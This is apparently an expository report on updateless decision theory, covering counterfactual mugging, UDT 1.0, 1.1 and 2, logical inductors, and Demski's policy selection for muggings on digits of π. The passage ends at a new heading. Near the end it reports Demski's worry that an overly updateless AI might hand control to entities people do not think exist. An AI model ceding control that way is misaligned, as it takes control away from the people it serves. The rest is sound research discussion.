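# Updatelessness for Policies and for Whole Reasoning Procedures

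## Predictors, policies and updating

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given its beliefs and values. On the usual account, the agent updates its beliefs on what it observes and then takes the action with the best expected result. An updateless agent instead acts as it would have chosen to act before it learned what it now knows. The two methods nearly always agree in ordinary life, but they can differ when another party predicts the agent and makes payments that depend on the prediction. What the agent would do in a situation that never arises can then earn or cost it money in the situation that does. An updateless agent deals with such a predictor by choosing in advance how it will respond to each thing it might observe.

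It is much less clear whether an agent can also choose its own thinking in advance. Agents learn by calculating as well as by observing. A predictor may stake money on a mathematical fact that the agent can work out, and it may read, imitate or even alter the agent's reasoning about that fact. To be updateless about a calculation, the agent would have to judge it from some prior standpoint, which would itself have to consist of reasoning. The writers who developed the updateless approach, many of them on the online forum LessWrong, have definite formulas for choosing responses in advance but only partial proposals for choosing one's thinking in advance, and some of them doubt that the full version is achievable.

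### A bet on a coin that has already landed

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) sets out the problem from which most of this discussion starts. The dollar amounts used here come from *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). Omega, the conventional name for a highly reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega predicts what the agent would have done after heads, and gives it $100 if it would have paid and nothing otherwise. The agent knows all this. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the $10.

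| | Result after heads | Result after tails | Expected value before the toss | Expected value after seeing heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$10 | +$100 | +$45 | −$10 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The +$45 is half of $100 minus half of $10. The last two columns have the same payments and differ only in which outcomes the agent averages over.

Nesov's own figures were $100 and $10,000, with the request coming after tails, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 before the toss. He also ruled out other reasons to pay. The deal happens once, so the agent cannot pay for the sake of its reputation with Omega, and paying changes nothing else in the world. With some warning, the agent could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it failed to hand over the $100. But it hears of the game only after the toss, so whether it pays depends only on how it reasons.

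Agents that follow evidential or causal decision theory, the two best-known decision theories, refuse. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe how each theory rates an action. Evidential decision theory takes the expected utility conditional on the agent performing the action, which measures how good it would be to learn that the agent had performed it. Causal decision theory uses a graph of causes and effects. It cuts the links between the action and its usual causes, sets the action by hand, and traces the effects forward. The two theories give different advice in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. In this game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The evidential agent treats its own cooperation as a sign that the copy cooperates too, so it cooperates,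 while the causal agent holds the copy's action fixed and defects.

This difference has no effect in counterfactual mugging. An agent that has seen heads gives tails a probability of zero, so paying indicates and causes only the loss of $10. The agent refuses under either theory because it decides using beliefs it has already updated. Eliezer Yudkowsky designed timeless decision theory with predictors in mind, but according to the Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an agent that follows it also refuses, because it does what it would have committed to given everything it has observed so far. The older LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, however, calls the theory's answer undefined.

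Yet LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that evidential and causal agents would have seen the value of agreeing if Omega had asked them before the toss. This is called dynamic inconsistency, where an agent wants its later self to do something that its later self will not want to do.

### Whether the other outcome should count

The standard objection to paying is that tails did not happen. The agent in front of Omega knows how the coin landed, and it can no longer receive the $100. Pointing out that the agent would have profited after tails does not answer the objector, who grants this but denies that it matters. Nesov raised much the same difficulty when he asked whether giving up real money for a purely counterfactual benefit could be an example of winning, LessWrong's usual test of a decision rule.

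The reply appeals to prior commitment. Before the toss, the agent would gladly have bound itself to pay, since doing so is worth $45 to it. Omega's prediction depends only on whether the agent would pay, not on whether it is bound to. So an agent that reliably does what it would have bound itself to do gets the $45 without a contract or any warning. One respondent to Nesov's post put this in terms of character, saying that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who does something in certain circumstances had better do it when those circumstances arise.

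The reply leaves a gap, because this agent made no commitment before the toss and it is now too late to make one. The objector can accept that the agent should now adopt a rule of paying in all future muggings, and still hold that paying in the current one is simply a loss. To answer this, a defender has to claim that the choice should be judged from before the toss, even for an agent that was not thinking about the matter then. The two sides disagree about what a decision rule is for. The defender rates rules by their average result across the situations an agent might face, while the objector rates them by their result from the situation the agent is actually in. Each side calculates correctly by its own standard, so more arithmetic will not settle the disagreement.

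Academic philosophers have debated a related point. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) held that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads agents to disaster only when they cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, shows that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. If the principle stood, a causal decision theorist could blame the lost $45 on the agent's inability to commit and leave the theory unchanged. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* is more conciliatory. It proposes treating paying as cooperation with one's past self, a consideration outside decision theory proper, and keeping the practical advice the same.

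Some variants of the case make paying easier to accept. In one, Omega asks for $10 whichever way the coin lands, then gives $100 to an agent that would also have paid if the coin had landed the other way. Agents that always pay gain $90 every time, while agents that never pay gain nothing. An agent can prefer the $90 without caring about outcomes that didn't happen, so this variant cannot show that an agent should pay when it is left with only a loss. In another variant, Omega predicts by simulating the agent. An agent that faces the request then cannot tell whether it is real or simulated, and if it is simulated, its answer determines whether the real agent receives $100. This gives even an updating agent some reason to pay, but only when Omega predicts by simulation.

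### Policies and procedures

In all these cases, Omega rewards a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Demski and colleagues write it as a function π from observations to actions, and count the agent's memories as part of the observation, so that one function covers all of the agent's behaviour. A procedure is the computation by which the agent forms beliefs and chooses an action, and different procedures can carry out the same policy.

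Suppose that the observation is a whole number on a card, and that the policy is to pay if the number is even and refuse if it is odd. One program checks the last digit. Another subtracts two repeatedly until it reaches zero or one. The programs have identical input-output tables, but on the number 1,000,000 the digit reader finishes almost at once, while the subtracting program needs half a million subtractions. Someone who ran both for a thousand steps would get an answer only from the digit reader. Tampering with subtraction inside the machine would change the subtracting program's behaviour but not the digit reader's.

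In ordinary counterfactual mugging, Omega pays any agent that would have handed over the $10, whatever went on inside the agent beforehand. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), the first statement of updateless decision theory, builds on a similar equivalence between programs that return the same output. If a program S′ always returns the same output as the agent's own program S, then choosing an output for S also determines how any program that calls S′ will run.

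Other predictors may respond to how an agent decides as well as to what it chooses. In April 2010 Dai described a game with a million boxes, which he later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. Omega spends 10^100 computing steps on predicting which box the agent will choose, and puts $1 million in every box except that one. The agent has 10^100 + 10^50 steps in which to decide, and no copy of Omega's program. No box is inherently better than another, so the agent's success depends on whether it reaches its choice by a computation that Omega cannot anticipate. Dai concluded more generally that many properties of a decision computation, besides its final output, might affect the agent's environment. It is disputed whether a problem that rewards such properties is a fair test of an agent.

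### Choosing an action, choosing a policy

Dai's algorithm of 2009 now goes by the name UDT 1.0. In the notation of Demski and colleagues, slightly simplified, the agent's response to an observation *o* is:

```
π*(o) = the action a, among those available at o,
        with the highest E_p( u | π*(o) = a )
```

Here *u* is the agent's utility, π is its policy, and E_p is the expected value under *p*, the agent's prior, meaning its beliefs before it observed anything. An updating agent would first condition *p* on the observation *o*, but the UDT 1.0 agent uses the original *p* to calculate the expected utility of each possible response to *o*. For the observation "heads", paying has an expected utility of ½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = 45 and refusing has an expected utility of 0, so the agent pays.

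Dai stated the idea in terms of programs. The agent is a program S, the world is a larger program that calls S, and the agent picks the output of S that gives the best outcome when the larger program runs. His world program for counterfactual mugging has a branch for each side of the coin. In one branch, the program calls S and subtracts the payment if S returns "give". In the other, it calls Omega's prediction routine and adds the reward if the routine predicts that S would return "give". The agent never sets the probability of either branch to zero. It can leave a branch out when comparing outputs if its output doesn't affect that branch, but here its output affects both.

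Dai noted that the agent must also estimate how accurate the prediction routine is. With the example's stakes of $10 and $100, a policy of paying has the higher expected value if Omega predicts correctly more than 55 per cent of the time, assuming it is equally accurate about agents that pay and agents that refuse.

An updateless agent still uses what it observes. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw the agent must state a probability that the next ball is red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The policy with the best average score over all orders of drawing is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls, which is one half at the start and four ninths if the first ball was red. A Bayesian who updated after every draw would give the same answers. The updateless agent reaches them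 by choosing in advance how to respond to each history of draws. Its answers differ from the Bayesian's only in problems where its response to one history affects what happens in another.

Whether an updateless agent should pay depends on its prior. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post of July 2009, raised the question of where the one-half in the calculation comes from. In Nesov's story the agent learns of the toss and its result together, so it may never have believed in the toss while giving each side a probability of 50 per cent. A reply to Nesov introduces another being, No-mega, which rewards only agents that would refuse Omega. Suppose that the agent meets No-mega with probability *q* and otherwise meets Omega, and that No-mega's reward is $100. Paying Omega is then worth 45(1 − *q*) dollars and refusing is worth 100*q*, so paying is better only if *q*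 is below 9/29, or about 31 per cent. An agent that updates can ignore No-mega once Omega has appeared, but an updateless agent keeps *q* at its prior value and goes on acting on it even if that prior was foolish.

UDT 1.0 also has a fault unrelated to the probabilities its prior assigns to coin flips. Demski and colleagues illustrate it with two buttons. An agent presses either a red or a green button, loses its memory of the press, learns that this is now its second turn, and presses again. It receives $10 if it pressed green both times, $5 if it pressed red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these payments throughout. Pressing green twice is best, but UDT 1.0 has the agent choose its response to each observation separately, and "first turn" and "second turn" are different observations. Suppose the agent assigns probability *r* to pressing red on the other turn, whatever it presses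 on this one. Then the expected payment is 5*r* dollars for red and 10(1 − *r*) dollars for green, so the agent presses red whenever *r* is above two thirds. It can therefore end up pressing red twice, with each press the best response to the other. If the two turns looked the same to the agent, a single choice would cover both, and UDT 1.0 would pick green.

Dai had found the fault in 2010 with a different puzzle. Omega copies the agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and has each choose A or B without communicating. Each copy gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. The copies reason alike, so if copy 1 finds nothing to choose between A and B and settles on A, copy 2 is liable to do the same. His repair, UDT 1.1, has the agent choose the whole policy at once:

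```
π* = the policy π, among all policies,
     with the highest E_p( u | π* = π )
```

In the button problem there are four policies. Pressing green twice is worth $10, pressing red twice is worth $5, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing, so the agent chooses green twice. In the copies problem two policies tie for best, "1 chooses A, 2 chooses B" and the reverse. Both copies run the same search, settle on the same policy, and each makes the choice that policy assigns to it. A defender of UDT 1.0 can correctly reply that a suitable prior would already contain the right correlation between the copies' choices, but then whoever supplies the prior has solved the problem for the agent.

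In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister (2011) writes the expected utility that a UDT 1.1 agent maximises as EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) U(*E*). The sum runs over possible histories *E* of the world, M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* if the agent implements the input-output mapping *f*, and U(*E*) is the utility of *E*. McAllister remarks that this calculation does not depend on any input, so an agent that has done it once and remembers the result never needs to calculate an expected utility again.

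That also makes UDT 1.1 unrealistic. With a hundred possible observations and two actions for each, there are more than 10^30 policies to compare. Demski and colleagues object that nobody could build a powerful agent that fixes all its responses in one big computation, because a realistic agent has to do some new thinking in a new situation. In UDT 2, which Dai sketched in January 2011, the agent chooses among programs it could turn itself into, instead of among input-output tables. At the same time, it chooses how many computing steps to take before turning itself into the chosen program. Dai left the precise formulation open, and when he reposted the sketch in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, he wrote that he was not very happy with it.

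### Uncertainty about mathematics

Thinking time matters because all these formulas assume that the agent can work out what follows from its having a given policy, which it must do to find the policy's expected utility. In Dai's setting, this means working out what certain programs output. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would supply the relevant probabilities, and called the handling of mathematical uncertainty an open problem.

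Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, explain it with a computer whose program the observer knows. The observer may be unsure of the output because the input came from a coin toss he did not see. Thinking will not help him there, and he has to look at the coin. He may also be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, and he has not worked that out. This second uncertainty is logical, and he can resolve it by calculation alone.

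Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this sort of doubt. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then every true statement, including "1 + 1 = 2", implies that it is a 7, in the logician's sense of "implies". A perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, which does not help an agent that has yet to calculate the digit.

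The partial solution of Garrabrant and colleagues is the logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them over time using a simulated market. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on a given day is the inductor's probability for the sentence, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 per cent. The traders are programs that buy and sell at these prices, and each must be able to compute its trades reasonably quickly (in polynomial time). Meanwhile, a slow deductive process proves theorems one after another. The prices must be set so that no such trader can earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

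This leads to sensible beliefs. Suppose the market trades shares in statements that particular distant digits of π are 7s, and there is no quick way to compute those digits. If the market kept pricing these shares at 30 cents, a trader could sell one for each of a long series of digits. It would pay out a dollar on about one share in ten, so it would gain about 20 cents a share on average, and its total profit would grow without limit. The requirement rules this out, so the prices must move towards 10 cents. When the deductive process reaches a particular digit, the price of that share can go to a dollar or zero. Traders that exploit a pattern among mathematical statements likewise pull the prices into line with it, often long before the inductor has the resources to check the statements themselves.

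All of this holds only in the long run. A trader can make only a finite profit from a finite stretch of bad prices, so the requirement allows an inductor to start with quite unreasonable beliefs and keep them for some time. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that they have only poor bounds on how fast the beliefs improve, that the algorithm uses resources inefficiently, and that it is not a method for making decisions.

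### Two levels of updatelessness

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* uses the logical inductor in a decision method. The agent runs an inductor for a short time and uses its beliefs at that stage to choose a policy. The policy's observation is the state of the same inductor after a much longer run, and the policy maps that state to an action. The agent therefore decides how to use the results of its later reasoning before it has them. In a comment on the post, Demski called the method "mostly updateless", in contrast to the total updatelessness of UDT 2, because the length of the short run determines how much the agent takes as known when it chooses the policy.

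*Doubts about Updatelessness*, a 2018 essay that grew out of a discussion with Demski, distinguishes the "partial version attained by policy selection" from updatelessness "in full generality", and doubts whether an agent can achieve the full version. This report uses its own labels for the two, calling the partial version policy-level updatelessness and the full version procedure-level updatelessness. An agent with policy-level updatelessness chooses only its policy updatelessly. Procedure-level updatelessness would extend that choice to the agent's own calculations, including those by which it arrives at its beliefs about mathematics.

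The two kinds of updatelessness do not differ for an ordinary coin toss. The agent can return to its beliefs before the toss by giving each side a weight of one half, without changing anything else it knows or its ability to reason. To return to a state in which it did not know a mathematical fact, however, the agent must go back to an earlier stage of its own reasoning, when its beliefs about many other things may also have been poor. Demski writes of the "chaos of a too-early market state". The branch that did not happen is also harder to make sense of than a coin landing tails. In counterlogical mugging, a distant digit of a mathematical constant replaces the coin, so in the other branch the digit has a value that it could not have had. Omega must somehow determine what the agent's calculations would have produced there.

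## Choosing a policy before calculating the digit

### From a coin to a digit of π

Nesov replaced the coin with a mathematical fact in September 2009, about six months after he first described the mugging. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Omega reports that the 10,000th decimal digit of π is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent that would have paid if it were even. A month earlier, Dai used an ordinary coin in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. There may be an older precedent outside LessWrong. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* cites a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran on Korff's work, and thinks it describes the same game and an attempt to generalise it to algorithms.

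When the outcome depends on a digit instead of a coin toss, the agent can learn it by thinking for long enough. An agent that calculates the digit before choosing is in the same position as one that has seen the coin land, and it will refuse to pay if it acts on its updated beliefs.

Omega also has to predict the agent differently. To find out what an agent would do after heads, Omega can run the agent's program on the input "heads". But Nesov shows that running the program isn't enough when the program calculates the digit itself instead of receiving it as an input. Take the 10,001st digit, which is a 5, and an agent that pays only if the digit is odd. Omega never asks for money when the digit is odd, so this agent can never lose any. But if Omega just runs the program, the program calculates a 5 and pays, so the agent wrongly appears to deserve the $10,000. Nesov's Omega therefore performs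 what he calls surgery. It finds the step that works out whether the digit is odd, overwrites the result with "false", and runs the altered program. The altered program doesn't pay, so the agent gets nothing.

One commenter objected that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if the 10,001st digit were even, because the answer depends on how Omega's code performs the surgery. Omega can objectively determine what the program would do if told that the digit was even, by entering that statement as an input and running the program unmodified. A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too*, a LessWrong post of March 2012, similarly argues that the mugging is undefined if the agent checks the digit for itself, but well defined if it doesn't, because Omega can then lie about the digit. The game is therefore easiest to make sense of when the agent cannot yet calculate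 the digit and settles its response in advance.

Nesov also described a version without surgery, in which the position of the digit is random. Omega's choice between position 10,000 and position 10,001 replaces the coin toss. To see what the agent would have done with an even digit, Omega runs the agent's program on position 10,000, where it calculates an 8. Every calculation is correct, and nobody has to suppose that π is different.

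Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, from March 2012, considers a related difficulty for parties with different utility functions who are to share an AI. They can agree now on how much weight each party's interests should get, but the weights will probably look wrong once they know more of the relevant mathematics. They can also leave the AI to work out the weights later, or bargain as if they knew even less than they do. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, written in 2013 after a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop, returns to the intuition about muggings. It says that a "stupid" agent that cannot calculate the logical coin should agree to pay, and contrasts this agent with a "smart" one. But the same agent may be unable to calculate a digit at first and able to later, so it needs a rule for which stage of its reasoning should determine whether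 it pays.

### Choosing with early beliefs and acting with late ones

In policy selection, which Demski proposed in December 2017, the agent decides at an early stage of its reasoning how it will use the later stages. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, he considers a numbered series of decision problems. An agent facing problem *n* can run a logical inductor up to day *n* of its simulated market, but it chooses its policy on a much earlier day, *f*(*n*). Demski gives the logarithm as an example of *f*. With logarithms to base 2, an agent that can run its market to day 1,048,576 chooses its policy on day 20.

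His definition, in slightly simplified notation, is this:

```
m      = f(n)
best   = the program p, among the candidates for problem n,
         with the highest E_m( U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p )
policy = a random candidate on exploration rounds, and best otherwise
action = policy(P_n)
```

Here E_m is the expected value at the prices on day *m*, so the agent picks the program that looks best on that day. The chosen program takes P_n, the prices on day *n*, as input and outputs the agent's action.

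The formula uses an unspecified problem *x* instead of *n* because on day *m* the market may not yet trade in sentences that mention a number as large as *n*. The agent therefore looks for the program that would do best in a problem whose early day is also *m*. With the logarithm rounded down, problems 1,048,576 through 2,097,151 all have day 20 as their early day. Demski expects little harm from leaving the problem unspecified, because the chosen program can later look up the prices of sentences about the actual *n*. He also assumes a stronger inductor than usual, one that even traders taking exponential time cannot exploit, so that the early prices of short sentences are reasonably good.

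On exploration rounds the agent picks a program at random, and the early market cannot predict which rounds these will be. Without these rounds, the agent could get stuck on a worse option. Suppose one option is worth 10 and another is worth 5, but the agent believes the first is worth −10. It would take the 5 every time and never discover its mistake. Exploration gives the market evidence about programs the agent would otherwise avoid.

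The list of candidates grows with *n* so that it eventually includes the best program. If it grows too fast, the chosen program will regularly do worse than the market predicted, because the highest of many uncertain estimates tends to be too high. A trader can profit from this by betting against all the programs with estimates near the top, which corrects the estimates. The list must therefore grow slowly enough to give such traders time to act. Demski did not work out how slowly that is, but he thought it quite likely that a suitable rate existed.

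One of the candidate programs takes whichever action has the highest expected utility at the late prices. An agent that selects this program acts like one that updates on all its calculations. Policy selection therefore includes ordinary decision-making as an option, and the agent departs from it only if its early beliefs favour another program.

In counterlogical mugging, Omega asks for $10 if some distant digit is even and, if it is odd, gives $100 to an agent that would have paid. On the early day, the market cannot calculate the digit, so it prices "the digit is even" at 50 cents. The program that follows the late prices will refuse to pay once they show that the digit is even, so it is worth nothing. The program that pays whenever Omega asks is worth $45, the same as paying in the game with a coin, so the agent selects it. That program still pays on day *n*, even though the market may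 by then have priced "the digit is even" at a full dollar.

The same agent uses its later calculations when it gains by doing so. Suppose someone offers it an even bet of $10 on whether the digit is odd or even. A program that always bets on "even" has an expected value of zero on the early day. A program that waits for the late price and bets accordingly is worth $10, if the market can calculate the digit by then. So the agent uses the digit in the bet but not in the mugging, although its beliefs about the digit are the same in both.

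Choosing early also makes the alternative value of the digit easier to understand. On day *m* both values are still open, so the agent can calculate an ordinary conditional expectation without supposing that a known mathematical truth is false. Demski thinks nothing better is available. He holds that an agent can view a decision problem from many levels of computing power, and that none of these views is uniquely correct. Omega still has to determine what the chosen program would have done with different late prices, but this is trivial if the program pays at any price.

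Demski did not expect policy selection to succeed on any problem where Dai's UDT 2 would fail. He told the researcher Paul Christiano that the advantage of policy selection was that he could define it precisely.

### Too early and too late

According to Demski, the agent pays as long as the market on day *f*(*n*) cannot calculate the digit. If that market gives probability *q* to the digit being even, the program that pays is worth 100(1 − *q*) − 10*q* dollars, or 100 − 110*q*. This is positive only if *q* is below 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Once the market can calculate that the digit is even, *q* is close to one, paying is worth about −$10, and the agent selects a program that refuses. With Nesov's stakes of $100 and $10,000, the agent would pay until *q* reached about 99 per cent, but it would still refuse if it had worked out the digit.

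A slower-growing *f* moves the choice to an earlier day, when the market can calculate fewer digits. The agent then pays in more muggings, but it also chooses with worse beliefs. If the inductor began by pricing "the digit is even" at 95 cents, the agent would refuse to pay even though the digit was far beyond what it could calculate. It might also not know that Omega's reward depends on its policy, and so choose more or less at random. Demski calls this a real trade-off and says that an agent has to take "crazier possibilities" seriously to pay in muggings on easier digits.

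Delaying good beliefs in this way can make the necessary run extremely long. The table below gives the day of the choice for three functions, and the length of run needed if the market took 1,000 days to reach sensible beliefs.

| *f*(*n*) | Day of the choice if the agent can run to day 1,000,000 | Day the agent must be able to reach for the choice to fall on day 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| log₂ *n* | about 20 | about 10^301 |
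| √*n* | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| *n*/2 | 500,000 | 2,000 |

Demski's results are asymptotic. They establish which policy the agent will settle on as *n* grows without limit, but not how long this will take. With the logarithm, an agent might never settle on it in practice. With *n*/2, it would reach sensible beliefs much sooner, but any digit it could calculate in half its available time would already count as known.

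The method works only if the agent chooses its policy after the market has learned how the game works and before the market can calculate the digit. The 10^100th digit of π, which Yuan (2016) asks for at the start of *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, leaves plenty of time because calculating it is far beyond any existing computer. An agent could learn a great deal about Omega, money and probability without getting any closer to that digit. Nesov's 10,000th digit leaves much less time, since an ordinary laptop can calculate it in well under a second.

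Stuart Armstrong, another commenter, suggested that the agent could look for muggings at the beginning and decide then what to do about them, or commit to ignoring whatever it learned about the coin. Demski replied that an inductor's initial beliefs are too poor for it to recognise a mugging. He accepted that ignoring the coin would work as a special rule, but doubted that all information divides neatly into things to ignore and things to update on. Policy selection is meant to be more general, because the agent chooses how its actions should depend on each piece of information.

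Demski returned to the question in February 2018 in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. He distinguished problems in which an updateless choice benefits the agent in the situation it is in from problems, such as counterfactual mugging, in which it benefits another possible self. He suspected that counterfactual muggings would always involve some compromise when the uncertainty was logical.

Demski's example is a counterfactual mugging that depends on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime. There are many partial tests for primality, some of them very quick, and Demski asks how many the agent may apply before it decides whether to take the gamble. He gives no figures, so suppose that the number is close to 10^100. Omega asks for $10 because the number is composite. If it had been prime, Omega would have given $1,000 to an agent willing to pay. About one number in 230 of this size is prime.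 Each small factor that the agent rules out raises the chance that the number is prime, until a full test shows that it isn't.

| What the agent has established before choosing | Probability that the number is prime | Expected value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Only its size | 0.43% | −$5.61 |
| It is not divisible by 2 | 0.87% | −$1.23 |
| It is not divisible by 2 or 3 | 1.30% | +$3.16 |
| It is composite | 0% | −$10.00 |

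The agent should refuse if it stops after either of the first two rows, pay if it stops after the third, and refuse if it finishes the calculation. Each of the four probabilities is correct given what the agent has established at that point. Telling the agent to choose before calculating the answer doesn't help much, because checking for divisibility by 3 is already part of the calculation. This difficulty is harder to see with a distant digit of π, because partial work on the digit usually doesn't change the odds.

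One reader wondered why Demski described policy selection as messy, citing a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage. The theorem shows that an agent whose preferences among acts meet certain conditions behaves as if it were maximising expected value. An "act" can be any function from what the agent doesn't control to what it cares about. A policy can be such a function, so choosing among policies seems as justified as choosing among actions. The reply was that policy selection is messy because, under logical uncertainty, it isn't clear how much the agent should think before it selects a policy. Savage's theorem justifies maximising expected value with the beliefs the agent has, but the dispute in the primality example is over which beliefs it should use.

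Another participant suggested that the agent should base its probabilities on how Omega chose the mathematical fact, not on its own ignorance of the fact at some artificial early stage. Someone pointed out in reply that this could commit the agent to very bad deals. The agent might give up $10 for the sake of $1 million in a world it had always thought incredibly unlikely, merely because Omega had thought that world likely. The participant conceded much of this but maintained that if Omega searches for complicated false statements and offers rewards that depend on their being true, the agent shouldn't pay, even if it can't tell that any particular statement is false.

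An agent that cannot calculate the digit is justified in using the 50-cent price from the earlier example only if Omega's choice of digit gives it no evidence about the answer. A logical inductor could learn from a long series of muggings that Omega was biased, but it would have no such record if the mugging were unique, as in Nesov's story.

### Whether the agent can tell that the digit is hard

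All this assumes that the early stage can estimate what would happen if the agent refused. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* tested the assumption in a model that uses proofs in place of probabilities. The agent can search only short proofs. The predictor can search medium-length proofs, which are long enough to simulate the agent completely, and there is a short proof that they are. Working out the logical coin takes a long proof. The model consists of two small programs:

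```
World:  if the coin is true and the agent pays, return -100
        if the coin is false, and some medium-length proof shows
           that "coin is true" implies "agent pays", return 10,000
        in any other case, return 0

Agent:  search the short proofs of statements of the form
           "if the agent does X, then the world returns Y
            if the coin is true and Z if the coin is false"
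        do the X with the highest Y + Z
```

Adding Y and Z ranks the options in the same order as giving each side of the coin a probability of one half.

The agent can find a short proof of what paying returns. If the agent pays, a medium-length proof can show this by simulating it, so the predictor will find a proof that the agent pays. Paying therefore returns −100 if the coin is true and 10,000 if the coin is false, a total of 9,900.

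Refusing could beat this only if the agent found a proof that a refuser also gets the 10,000. That would require a medium-length proof that "coin is true" implies "agent pays". But if the agent refuses, there is also a medium-length proof that it refuses. Together, these would give a medium-length proof that the coin is false, and the model assumes that only a long proof can settle the coin. So the agent never finds a better option than paying, and it pays.

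The commenter pointed out a serious weakness in his own result. The person who set up the model knows that the coin is hard, but the agent doesn't. As far as the agent can show, there may be a medium-length proof that the coin is false. A false statement implies anything, so there would then be a medium-length proof that "coin is true" implies "agent pays" for every agent, including those that refuse. The predictor would reward them too, and refusing would bring a total of 10,000, more than the 9,900 from paying.

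To exclude this possibility, the agent would have to prove that no medium-length proof shows the coin to be false. That is at least as hard as proving that medium-length proofs never lead to a contradiction, because anything can be proved from a contradiction, including that the coin is false. An agent limited to short proofs cannot do this. It can therefore work out a definite value for paying but not for refusing, and this is the only reason it pays.

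The defect becomes obvious if the reward is 50 instead of 10,000. The total for paying is now −50 and the total for refusing is zero, so the agent ought to refuse. But it still cannot prove that refusing gives zero. Paying is again the only option whose total it can prove, so it pays. The agent would accept both good and bad muggings, so it is not weighing the gamble's payoffs correctly, even if it gives the right answer in Nesov's case.

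The commenter believed that this was the main problem with logical coins in general. An agent too weak to calculate the coin is also too weak to prove that the coin is hard, so it can never rule out that it will soon find the answer. He expected agents that use logical induction to face the same difficulty.

Demski disagreed, arguing that a logical inductor does not need a proof that a coin is hard. It can guess, either from cryptographers' assumptions about which calculations are difficult or from experience. If every quick method has failed on a long series of similar digits, the inductor can become confident that the next digit will be hard too. If it has no grounds for such a guess, Demski argued, it is right to take seriously that the coin may be easy and that the predictor may work it out.

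The model's payoffs suggest that a rough guess would be enough. Let *h* be the probability that some medium-length proof shows the coin is false, if it is false. Refusing has an expected total of 10,000*h* and paying has 9,900, so the agent should pay unless *h* is above 99 per cent. If the reward is only 50, refusing is worth 50*h* and paying is worth −50, so the agent should always refuse. An agent with probabilities can therefore tell a good mugging from a bad one, which the agent with short proofs could not do.

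The commenter granted that Demski might be right, but thought updatelessness would then be easy to build in. The agent would spend a small, fixed amount of time choosing a successor program with a high expected utility, and then run it. The successor would calculate the coin if the agent had to bet on it, and pay if Omega asked for money. But this is very close to policy selection and has the same fault. A reply noted that the inductor's beliefs might be quite bad after only a short run, so the chosen program could be terrible. The inductor also needs time to learn that a coin is hard to calculate, but with more time it can calculate more coins.

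### Whether there is a rule for *f*

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski called policy selection "just a dirty trick" that provides no insight. He said that in practice everything would depend on choosing *f* carefully, and he had no principle for doing so. He still thought the method worth recording because it solved more problems at once than any other trick he knew. He ended by asking whether there was a principled way to find the right moment to choose a policy. He wrote that he would be surprised if there were, but also surprised if there were nothing formal to say about it.

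In a comment from about 2024, Richard Ngo proposed adding another layer. The agent would run its inductor to day *f*(*f*(*n*)) and use those beliefs to decide how to use its beliefs from day *f*(*n*), which it would then use to decide how to use its beliefs from day *n*. If *f* is the base-2 logarithm and *n* is 1,048,576, the agent makes the first choice on about day 4 and the second on day 20. By day 20 the agent may have learned something it would have been better off ignoring, and the choice made on day 4 can protect it from that.

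Martín Soto agreed that extra layers would help in particular cases. But the first choice now rests on even poorer beliefs than before, so the agent is better protected from its later knowledge but makes sillier decisions at the start. Somebody also has to decide how fast *f* should grow, because Ngo's rule only covers how the agent should use a given *f*.

Demski replied to Ngo that it would be better in principle to respect human intuitions about which things to be updateless about. He thought an AI that was too updateless might hand over control to entities that people do not think exist, because it would keep bargaining over possibilities that further thought would have ruled out. He also thought an AI that updated too much might miss the benefits of superrationality, in which agents that reason alike cooperate without communicating.

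Soto went further and argued that the problem has no general solution. A market state that is too early is chaotic because it has not updated on enough information, while knowledge does harm in a counterfactual mugging because the agent has updated on too much. To stop at the right point in every case, the agent would already have to know which information it wanted to update on. It could work this out by thinking long and hard, but then it would have updated on everything. Otherwise, it would have to be lucky enough to start with the right prior.

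This argument counts against using a single *f* for all problems, but Soto accepted that some choices of *f* might work better than others on the problems agents actually face. Distant digits of π are an easy case because almost any moderately early day will do. Primality is harder because the agent can hardly learn anything about the number without changing the odds. Soto therefore agreed with Demski that people should study the human prior and the actual range of problems instead of looking for a general, mathematically proven solution.

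## A predictor with less computing power than the agent

### Newcomb's problem

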